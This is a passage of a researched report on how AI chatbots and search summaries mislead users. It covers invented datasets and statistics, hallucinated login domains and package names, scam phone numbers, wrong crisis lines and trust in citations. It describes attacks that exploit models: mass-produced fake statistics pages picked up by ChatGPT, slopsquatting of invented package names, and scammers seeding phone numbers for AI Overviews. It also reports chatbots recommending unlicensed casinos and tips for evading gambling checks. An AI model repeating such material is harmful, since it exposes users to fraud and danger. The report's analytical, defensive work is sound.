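In *Investigation of ChatGPT Use in Research Data Retrieval*, Yamasaki, Tomiura and Shimizu (2023) gave ChatGPT the abstracts of research papers and asked what data someone would need to write each paper. In 65% of cases, its answers led to the data that the paper had cited. The other 35% could include real alternatives, vague answers and invented datasets, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

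*Comparative analysis of ChatGPT and Re3Data.org for finding data repositories* (Chukanova, 2024) compares GPT-3.5 with a registry of sites that store research data. Chukanova considers it an advantage that ChatGPT's recommendations complemented the registry's instead of duplicating them. This is an advantage only if the extra repositories exist, because an invented repository would also be missing from the registry.

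No published study seems to have checked whether the datasets in a large sample of chatbot recommendations exist, so any percentage for invented datasets would be a guess. Web links have been studied on a larger scale, with Rao and colleagues testing more than 168,000 in one experiment.

No one seems to have tested how often models invent DOIs or accession numbers for datasets. The nearest evidence is about papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which models cited real papers, and the title was consistently the most accurate part of the reference and the DOI the least accurate. If the same is true of datasets, a reader whose DOI link fails should search for the title before concluding that the dataset is invented.

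It is also unclear how much web search helps. The closest test from 2026 concerns "skills", packages of instructions that people install to extend an AI agent. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) reports that 49.4% of the distinct skill names that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended did not exist, even though the model could search and the prompt told it to verify names. The figure for GLM-4.5-Air was 51.4%. A search for "file-system-operations" returns many relevant pages because file systems are a common subject, but those pages don't show that a registry lists a skill of that name. Claude Code, a coding agent, was far more cautious and recommended nothing for 90.9% of prompts, but 34.6% of the names it did give were invented.

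A search for London hydrant data could mislead a model in the same way by returning pages about hydrants, fire stations and open data. Many skill names are ordinary descriptive phrases, so the comparison is weaker for datasets with distinctive names like "British Household Panel Survey", which a search can confirm. A search is probably less likely to expose an invented dataset when its title is generic, as many government dataset titles are.

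### Wrong figures credited to official statistics

Many people who ask about data want a number rather than a file. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested this with a request for annual growth rates in the G7, a group of seven large economies. They asked ChatGPT for a table covering 2018 to 2025, with the data taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) gives the results:

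| How the researchers asked | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

The percentages presumably refer to individual growth rates, since 34% of ten tables would be 3.4 tables. Each complete table would contain 56 rates, so the test covers many figures but only one question. The model can also copy its previous table within a conversation, so its answers are not independent. The gap between 34% and 17% may therefore come from one first table that happened to be better and was then copied.

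The 14% is the most surprising result, because loading the publication should have made the task easier: the model no longer had to reproduce the figures from its training or search for them. Five prompts in one conversation are too few to show that loading the publication made the answers worse, but it did not solve the problem.

This is the closest documented case to invented figures credited to a real statistical body, because the prompt specified the source and most of the figures were wrong. Some of the wrong figures may have been genuine ones from an older issue, since the IMF revises its estimates. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) describe such answers as "dangerously 'reasonable'". Walker and colleagues had argued that a chatbot's fiction is not a problem when it is very close to the truth. That may be true of a slightly wrong title, since a reader can still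 use it to find the dataset. But a slightly wrong growth rate is worse than an absurd one, because readers are less likely to check it.

A smaller British test shows how hard it is to tell an invented figure from an outdated or mislabelled one. In *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (Market Research Society, 2025), two data scientists asked chatbots and search tools for the UK's quarterly GDP growth in 1973. They compared the answers, some of which appear below, with figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

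| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Perplexity, one run | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Llama without search, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
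| Llama without search, fourth run | −0.7% | 0.5% | −1.9% | 2.8% |

ChatGPT's answer differs from the ONS figures only in the first two quarters. The ONS appears to have revised those quarters between 2018 and 2025, so ChatGPT may have found old official figures. Google's summary looks far worse, but it may also contain real numbers. Compounding the four ONS figures gives growth of 3.7% over the whole year, which matches one of the summary's two figures for the fourth quarter. That figure may be growth since the same quarter of the previous year, mislabelled as growth since the previous quarter. The right ONS page was the first ordinary search result.

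Jaan Nellis, one of the data scientists, told Research Live (*Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*) that most of the errors came from search software choosing old pages with outdated figures. The clearest case of guessing is Llama, which had no search tool and gave fourth-quarter figures ranging from −0.9% to 3.6% over four runs. DeepSeek without search also made up numbers, but it labelled them as examples.

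The test consisted of one question on two days in June 2025, so it can't rank the tools. The answers also changed between runs. On the second run, Copilot was completely right and ChatGPT declined to answer. When Nellis and his co-author returned in September, Google's chatbot and search summary agreed.

Official statistics are difficult partly because a simple request can match many sources. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), a set of slides for a statistics meeting, lists 20 possible sources for a request for G7 growth and inflation indicators, including the World Bank, Bloomberg and national statistical offices. The indicators also have similar names, such as "GDP price index" and "GDP price deflator".

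The IMF's StatGPT has the language model write a database query instead of a figure. Software sends the query to a statistical agency's database and returns the published figure. This is similar to attaching a link instead of having the model type one. The method should prevent invented figures, but the model could still choose the wrong data series.

### Invented statistics on real pages

A search system can also find invented statistics on a real page. In March 2026 Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how websites become visible in AI answers, had GPT-4.1 write about 50,000 pages of statistics in one day and put them on a new website. The pages covered subjects such as e-commerce and social media in 200 countries, and nobody checked the numbers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, reports that the project cost about $50, including 15,000 further articles.

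Google indexed almost all the pages within a week, but two updates to its search engine soon made them much less visible. The software that fetches pages for ChatGPT users kept requesting them, about 72,000 times in 30 days. A request doesn't mean that ChatGPT cited the page, so the number of answers affected is unknown.

After seven months, the figures had appeared in an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a Qatari financial group's investment research. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, also reports finding them in ChatGPT's answers, and he attributes their spread mainly to ChatGPT. He works for a company that specialises in visibility in AI answers, so he has an interest in showing how much it matters.

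These statistics would pass most citation checks because the link opens, the page contains the figure, and the answer may copy it exactly. But the survey or measurement behind the figure doesn't exist. To discover this, a reader has to look for who collected the data and how, and notice that the page doesn't include this information.

### Why datasets are hard to check

A reader can check whether a paper exists by searching for its title in a few large indexes and looking at the journal's table of contents. Datasets are more scattered. Walker and colleagues report that by 2023 Google Dataset Search covered more than 45 million datasets from over 13,000 websites, but a catalogue can still miss data that researchers use. *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026) describes a system that finds datasets through the papers that mention them. Specialists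 judged some of these datasets useful but had not known about them before. A dataset can therefore be real even if an expert has never heard of it.

Differences in naming can also make a real dataset hard to find. Walker and colleagues cite a study of the British government's data site in which a search for "housing stock" found almost twice as many datasets as one for "housing supply". If a chatbot paraphrases a title, a search for the paraphrase may miss the real dataset. A publisher may also rename a series or merge it with another.

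A dead link is also weak evidence that a dataset never existed. *SeDa* (2026) describes a dataset search system tested on about 300 real user queries. When its developers turned off the filter for dead links, the results contained substantially more of them. Most of those links presumably belonged to datasets that had moved or gone offline, because the system retrieves records instead of generating them.

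Even real datasets take time to find. In a pilot for *AutoDataset* (2026), three researchers searched by hand for five recently published datasets. Each search usually took 4 to 9 minutes, mostly spent scanning PDFs and checking links. A researcher looking for an invented dataset has to decide when to give up, because there is nothing to find.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resource Rational Dataset Search Interfaces*, surveyed 41 people who work with data and interviewed ten of them. They found that people limit their effort by first screening datasets on details that are quick to check, such as the title, description and publisher, and then looking closely only at promising candidates. One participant was reassured just to see that documentation existed, even when it wasn't useful. This screening is a sensible way to choose among real datasets, but it gives little protection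 against invented ones, because a language model can write a convincing title and description in seconds.

The deeper checks are harder to fake but take more work. The same participant had to open the file to learn which variables a dataset contained, and some column names made no sense without a separate guide. Other participants asked colleagues or the data's publisher. One had trouble searching an organisation's internal database, but a colleague could point to the right dataset.

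Access restrictions can make it impossible to tell from outside whether a dataset exists. The London Fire Brigade might keep a complete hydrant file for its own crews and never publish it. An answer that called the file public would be wrong, but the data would exist. A reader would find no download whether the file was unpublished or nonexistent, and might learn which only by writing to the brigade.

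### Invented archive records

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which keeps widely used archives on war and humanitarian work, has warned researchers about references from chatbots. Its *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* (Vergano, December 2025) gives two examples of nonexistent sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Other institutions had complained earlier, according to heise online's *AI*.

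The notice exaggerates when it claims that generative AI tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. In Walker and colleagues' workshops, the chatbots' most common statement about their own abilities was that they could not help. The main problem for an archive is that researchers can't tell from the wording whether the chatbot had any basis for a reference.

Sarah Falls, who leads work with researchers at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A journal article has many copies, and if its citation gives volume 12, pages 1 to 10, a librarian can open that volume and check those pages. A letter in an archive may exist in only one copy. The catalogue may describe the box it is in without listing each letter, and an old reference may use a number that the archive has since changed.

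A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before any search, that a requested item is real, and let c be the share of real items that the catalogue lists. If an invented item never matches an entry, then after a failed search the probability that the item is real is:

p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a cited source has a 50% chance of existing before anyone searches for it. If it is an article and the index lists 99% of real articles, a failed search lowers that chance to about 1%. If it is an archive record and the catalogue lists only 60% of the archive's individual records, the chance is still about 29%. These coverage figures are illustrative, but they show why a librarian can confidently reject an invented article, while an archivist may have to keep looking.

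According to the ICRC's notice, a search can also fail because the citation is incomplete or another institution holds the document. Real records can also become unavailable. ICRC's *Digitization of archives our FAQ* advises visitors to send requests early so that archivists can tell them if a file is no longer open to the public.

Some users suspect that the archive is hiding something. The ICRC states that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* reports Falls's impression that people don't believe librarians who say a record doesn't exist. The suspicion is hard to dispel because archives do keep some real files closed.

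Staff at the Library of Virginia estimate that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those questions contain hallucinated citations, and the library has not said how many, so the 15% is not a rate of invented sources, though it is often mistaken for one. The estimate may also include people who used ChatGPT only to word a question about a real record.

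Library staff have to check a request whether or not the record exists. Falls said the library would ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose when a reference came from AI. It would probably also limit the time staff spend on verification. This would protect the staff, but some requests for real, poorly catalogued records would also go unanswered.

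## Answers that send people to harmful sites, phone numbers and services

An invented archive reference mostly wastes a librarian's time, but a wrong login page or phone number can cost the user money, and a wrong crisis line can leave someone without help. Only some of these errors are hallucinations, and the right remedy depends on how the harm arises. The model may invent an address that a criminal can later register. A search may return a scammer's real page or phone number, which the answer then repeats. The answer may also name a real service that is unlicensed, out of date or in the wrong country.

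### Login addresses from memory

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes a 2025 test by Netcraft, a company that detects and removes phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords). Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. It worded the questions like a user who had lost a bookmark or wanted to be sure of the official site. The answers contained 97 different domains (the part of a web address that somebody registers). Of these, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft doesn't mention a search tool, so the models probably generated the addresses without looking them up. They did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global brands, which fits that explanation.

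Netcraft's 34% is a share of the different domains the model gave, not of its answers, so it doesn't support the company's inference that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of its different domains are wrong. Netcraft doesn't say how many questions it asked. If it asked ten per brand, each answer gave one domain, and each wrong domain appeared once, fewer than 7% of the answers would have been wrong.

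The test shows that people could be harmed, but not that anyone has reached a fake site through an invented address. The 28 domains also differ in risk, because anyone can register an unregistered domain, while a parked one already has an owner. Some may be old addresses that a brand let lapse rather than invented ones, but they would be just as useful to an impostor.

*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much larger test. The team put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, cheap models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million web addresses. About 37% led nowhere, and security databases flagged 0.61% as malicious. But the team designed its prompts to elicit made-up addresses. One asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal marketplace's campaigns, a page that may never have existed for the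 public. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary questions produce dead addresses.

In about half of the addresses that led nowhere, the model had named a real site and made up only the path, so only the site's owner could put a page there. Unit 42 classified just 10.8% of the addresses that led nowhere, or about 87,000, as having an invented domain that nobody had registered. This seems inconsistent with the headline figure of 250,000 unregistered domains, since 87,000 addresses can't contain that many. The categories may overlap, but the published figures don't show how.

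The team then watched for registrations. In five cases, someone registered or re-registered a listed domain 23 to 51 days after the models had produced it. One domain became a fake postal marketplace that collected card details, and another offered a malicious Android app.

These cases show that criminals and models sometimes produce the same names, but not that the criminals got the names from models. The watch list held more than 270 domains per brand, and phishers have long combined brand names with words like "login", so some matches would occur anyway. In a sixth case, a criminal had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The team doesn't identify any victims who arrived through an AI answer.

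A chatbot can avoid most of these errors by looking up the official site instead of writing its address from memory. Brands can't realistically pre-register every domain a chatbot is likely to invent because, as Netcraft notes, the variations are endless. Blocklists are slow to include a new domain because it has no history of abuse.

An invented phone number may cause harm without an attacker, because it may already belong to someone. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* reports that people who searched Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the number of AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. Callers left reports meant for the police, about matters such as erratic drivers, on his voicemail. Mitchell concluded that Google's AI had made up the number, because it appeared nowhere else online.

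### Invented software packages

Researchers have measured a similar problem in programming more thoroughly. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a programmer installs by name, usually from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Anyone can upload a package to these registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name, and programmers who then follow the recommendation will install the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

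*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. Few of the models' code samples included an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million package names they collected, 19.7% were missing from the package registries.

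They also took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The persistent names are dangerous because an attacker needs a name that later users will also receive. In a separate check, three of four models distinguished real names from ones they had invented with more than 75% accuracy. As in the experiments on invented papers, the models had some of the information they needed to avoid the error.

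Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from mid-2023 to mid-2024 | 5, from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of names, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented share of names, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
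| Different invented names | 205,474 | 2,282 |

The rates are only roughly comparable. Spracklen and colleagues included packages that the models listed when asked, whereas Churilov took names from install commands and from the lines of code that load a package. A package's name in code sometimes differs from its name in the registry, so earlier versions of the 2026 study counted many correct names as invented. Fixing this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

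Churilov also found that after about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names (roughly 1%) had been registered. One had carried malware, and the purpose of most of the others is unknown because the study didn't inspect their contents. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

There is less evidence of actual victims. According to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*, a researcher at Lasso Security registered one invented name as an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The experiment shows that an invented name can attract real traffic, but automated systems also download packages, so the figure isn't a count of people.

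Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* describes a malicious npm package, published under a name that models invent, that still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026. These downloads were probably harmless, because npm had already placed the package under a security hold, which according to Churilov means replacing it with a placeholder. Xygeni, however, treats them as a sign that the attack was still drawing victims.

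People can also spread an invented package name by accident. Aikido, another security company, found one in coding-agent instructions that had spread to 237 code repositories. After its researcher claimed the name, the package kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which the company attributes to agents following the instructions.

Unlike the web, each package registry is controlled by one organisation, which can refuse to register certain names. All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, which made up about 42% of all the invented mentions. Blocking a fairly short list could therefore prevent many bad installs, and PyPI already prohibits some names. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes software that aims to rule out invented names while the model is writing. However, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, comparing names with a registry doesn't help once an attacker has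 registered one. The check would then find a real package without showing whether it is safe.

### Scam numbers and phishing pages from real websites

In 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number, called the one in the AI Overview, and reached a scammer. According to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the scammer knew the shuttle prices and pickup points, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two fraudulent charges on his credit card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

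The Washington Post found this number linked to several cruise lines on a web forum, in Google and in ChatGPT, so the model had not invented it. WIRED suggests that scammers publish such numbers beside well-known company names on obscure pages, and that AI Overviews picks them up without checking them properly.

In a similar case reported by Android Authority, a Reddit user asked Google how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines booking and got a number whose owners tried to charge callers hundreds of dollars. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a case in India in which someone claiming to represent the delivery service Swiggy Instamart asked the caller to share their screen and accept a payment request. The correct answer was that Swiggy Instamart has no phone line, only chat support. A scammer's number has little competition online when there is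 no official one.

The OECD incident monitor's 2025 entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* also mentions financial losses and unauthorised charges. It is evidence that the problem is real but can't show how common it is.

Google told The Washington Post that AI Overviews directs people to official contact details for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the newspaper's examples and was working on rarer queries. It told WIRED that its anti-spam protections were "highly effective". Neither statement included an error rate, so outsiders can't judge the claim. ChatGPT can keep giving out a scam number after the page it came from is gone. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the cruise number seemed to be gone and that ChatGPT's information can take time to catch up.

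Phishing pages can enter answers in the same way. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, the first link led to an imitation hosted on Google's free website service, and the real site appeared lower down. Netcraft blames the AI and rules out manipulation of search rankings, but gives no evidence of how the page got into the results. It reports no victims of this link.

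Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven AI search products, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They started with about 24,000 addresses from databases of malicious websites, kept the ones they could still open and verify, and sampled 100. GPT-4o extracted five keywords from each page, and the researchers queried the products with the keywords, the address or a natural question. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited harmful content directly.

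Those figures describe a worst case, because most people don't search with five keywords from a phishing page, and even fewer paste in its address. Responses were riskiest for address queries, less risky for keywords and safest for natural questions. The test shows that these products would pass on malicious pages when a query matched them closely, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens to ordinary users.

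Some outsiders build a whole set of pages to support a fraud. Netcraft describes a fake service for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, whose creator promoted it through tutorials, forum posts and code projects. At least five people copied the harmful code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tool use. Luo and colleagues report the case with the clearest lasting loss. In November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT that sent him to a fake Solana service, possibly the one Netcraft describes.

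A test for invented links would miss all of these scams, because the pages are real. To catch them, the system has to judge whether a source is reliable for the specific fact. A forum can be a good source on whether a cruise is enjoyable but a bad one for the cruise company's phone number. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google already has vetted business information and should take such numbers only from there. One said users would be safer if Google showed no AI Overviews for these searches.

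Filters for suspicious links can also flag many harmless ones. Luo and colleagues built a defence that dealt with about 83% of high-risk responses but also labelled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious. In a collection like Unit 42's, where about 61 of every 10,000 addresses are malicious, a filter with that error rate would flag about 3,400 of the harmless ones. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, or developers would make the filter less strict.

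### Real services that are wrong for the person asking

Crisis lines usually serve one country, so a real number can be useless to someone in another. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study that tested 29 chatbot apps with messages from a simulated user whose suicide risk increased. By the study's criteria, none responded adequately, 15 met only a looser standard, and 14 were fully inadequate. Wojciech Pichowicz, a co-author of the study, said in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* that most apps gave American numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only slightly more than half gave the right emergency number.

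Other numbers are out of date. A RAND study found that ChatGPT consistently gave an older number for the American suicide line instead of 988, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. CNN had found the same error earlier, according to SPRC's *ChatGPT’s Responses to Suicide, Addiction, Sexual Assault Crises Raise Questions*. The old number kept working when the service introduced 988, so this mistake is much less dangerous than giving a US number to someone in Poland.

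Both errors can occur without invention or manipulation. American numbers, especially the older one, probably appear more often in the models' training text than the number the user needs. Developers could keep a list of helplines by country, record the date of each check, and have software insert the right number when the user's location is available.

An answer that gives a correct phone number can still be unsafe. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported in August that leading chatbots had become better at recognising overt signs of suicidal intent but still struggled with subtle ones over longer conversations. Some responses urged the user to seek help but also supplied the harmful material the user had requested. Older systems more often supplied it without a safety message.

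Google's health summaries show that a search answer can be dangerous even when it links to respectable organisations. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an AI Overview warned people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Specialists said that doctors normally recommend the reverse and that patients who followed the summary could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) recounts that another summary wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, and that the mental health charity Mind called some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous advice".

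According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. A summary can link to a reputable source and still give wrong advice. The linked page may not contain the advice, in which case the citation doesn't support it, or the summary may have left out a condition, such as the kind of patient the advice applies to. The experts' judgements are good evidence that the advice was dangerous, but not of how many patients followed it.

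Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that, ten days after the first report, Google had removed some of the summaries, including ones with misleading information about liver function tests. Removing individual summaries is a limited fix because, as the cancer charity Eve Appeal found, an identical search could produce a different summary from different sources. For the same reason, a check of one answer may not apply to the next. Warnings might help, but Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google does not display its existing warnings prominently enough.

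Gambling answers raise a question of policy more than accuracy. *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026), from the British charity CARE, describes a Guardian test in which ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all recommended unlicensed casinos. Some gave tips on getting around checks that protect vulnerable people, and only two gave information about help for problem gambling. Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) tested seven chatbots in ten European countries for *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*. Meta AI recommended unlicensed casinos in response to 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini to 26 and ChatGPT to 22, according to AlienWP's *AI chatbots recommending unlicensed online casinos, European investigation finds*.

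Some of those prompts asked for sites that don't require proof of age, which comes close to asking for unlicensed sites, and the chatbots may have answered them accurately. OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026) describes the result as direct harm to vulnerable people. But the counts come from journalists' prompts, so they show what a chatbot will tell a gambler who asks and don't measure how many gamblers have asked.

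Better retrieval alone wouldn't solve this problem. A developer also has to decide that the product shouldn't recommend unlicensed casinos or help people evade self-exclusion schemes, through which gamblers ban themselves from gambling. The software could then check casinos against the regulator's list for the user's country. Melnychenko's *AI chatbots recommend illegal casinos and ways to bypass GamStop* reports that developers promised stronger safeguards after the findings appeared.

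### Comparison with ordinary search

Ordinary search results have carried impostor phone numbers and sites for years. Ovide (2024) links to earlier reports on airline customer service scams and on Google search ads that impersonated government websites despite a ban. *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* calls searching for login pages and software "a minefield" because of manipulated rankings and malicious ads. Rivlin might have found the same false number without an AI summary.

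Search engines do remove many dangerous pages. *PhishMatch* (2021), a paper on a phishing detection tool, notes that Google looks for phishing pages as it crawls the web and keeps them out of its index. The tool relies on this filtering when it treats the top 20 results of any search with more than 10,000 results as safe. The filtering doesn't cover advertisements, and it probably does little against false phone numbers, because a scammer can post one in a comment on a genuine review site, which isn't a phishing page. An AI search product that uses the same index would have the same protection and the same weaknesses.

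AI answers can contain invented sites and phone numbers, a risk that a list of indexed pages doesn't carry. They can also omit context that might have exposed a fake number. A summary may give the number without showing that it came from a forum, whereas a list of results would show both the forum and the cruise line's own site two lines below.

Unlike a plain list of links, an AI system can explain which site is official. Luo and colleagues gave a lower risk rating to responses that cited a malicious site but warned about it or identified the real one. Natural questions also produced safer responses than keywords, which is encouraging because people tend to ask chatbots natural questions.

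Google says the accuracy of AI Overviews is "on a par" with its other search features, including featured snippets, the web page extracts it shows above ordinary results. But featured snippets are also automatic answers, and they too can repeat a scammer's number. A more useful test would put the same everyday requests for phone numbers and login pages to an AI search product and an ordinary search engine on the same day, and count how often the first number or link was fraudulent, with advertisements counted separately. The sample would need to be very large, because Google describes the scam cases as "rarer queries", so a few hundred common searches might turn up none.

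## How citations affect trust, and how often people check them

Trust in answers is well placed if people believe accurate answers more than inaccurate ones. A feature that makes people believe every answer a little more, right or wrong, increases trust without making it better placed.

People often argue that citations make AI answers safer:

1. Readers can check an answer by opening its sources.
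2. Enough readers do.
3. So readers catch the errors, including invented sources, before they do harm.

Opening one link takes seconds, but a deep research report can have more than 100 links, and checking that many at a minute each would take more than an hour and a half. Finding a dataset that the answer names but doesn't link to can take even longer. A working link also doesn't guarantee that the information is accurate. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can be wrong or misleading, so citations can create "a false sense of trust".

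Whether enough readers check citations depends on how many people read the same text. A newspaper article with 10,000 readers needs only a few checkers, because any of them can get it corrected for everyone. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so no one will check it if that person doesn't.

### Trust in answers with random citations

Citations could do harm if they make people believe answers they don't check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 paid participants in March 2024. Each participant typed ten of their own questions into a website and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. Those who saw citations got either valid ones, which were pages Google returned for the text of the answer, or random ones taken from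 other participants' questions. Both kinds appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the address only if they moved the mouse over a number.

Answers without citations got an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised the rating by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27.

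The paper concludes that citations raised trust even when they were random. But its two estimates put trust only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and it doesn't test whether that difference is distinguishable from zero. With about 870 answers in one group and 1,064 in the other, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The 0.27-point penalty is also puzzling. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had one, and in the rest they couldn't tell a random citation from a valid one. The random-citation answers they did check had an average rating of 7.55, but there were too few of them to lower the group's average by even 0.1 points. Most of the penalty probably came from chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis makes such differences look more reliable than they are, because it treats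 ten ratings from one person as if ten people had given them.

The same flaw weakens the main result, but an overall gain of about 0.4 points is probably still real. If so, it supports the researchers' conclusion better than their comparison of random and valid citations does. Participants rated more than 90% of the cited answers without seeing where the citation led, so the source's relevance can't have directly influenced those ratings.

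The experiment can't show whether this trust was well placed, because nobody graded the answers. Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, but Ding and colleagues theorize that people check because they already have doubts.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, recorded by software on their devices. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages and an ordinary result on 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

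The 1% figure may be slightly too low because Pew collected the search pages again in April, when some summaries may have changed, and recorded only the first three links in each. But even counting clicks on ordinary results, people clicked a link on only about one visit in eleven.

Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, so the summaries themselves may not be why people clicked less. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data, accounting for differences between users and for the length and form of the search. The gap in clicks remained, though it narrowed for longer searches, and they say they can't establish cause from the data.

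*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside site from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This comparison is rough because a ChatGPT session can contain many questions, and some sessions, such as those spent drafting an email, never involved a web search. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it in the ten months. People whose other browsing at the time was mostly academic opened links more often, in 12.9% of ChatGPT sessions.

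In surveys, people report clicking much more. In 2026, 42% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news sources, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives 4% from the same research, but as a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the research, cautions in the podcast that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better. The tracking data suggest that many people do one or the other, although the data cover an earlier period, one country and every kind of question.

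A click is also an imperfect measure of checking. Some people click to read more, and others check an answer by running a new search, which these studies don't count as opening a source.

### Checking by other means

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded every page that 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, with working links, and about half of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could also use a web search button, other chatbots or any site they liked. Only 1% of the pages they opened, excluding AI tools, were links from the chatbot, so people who wanted to check an answer nearly always looked elsewhere.

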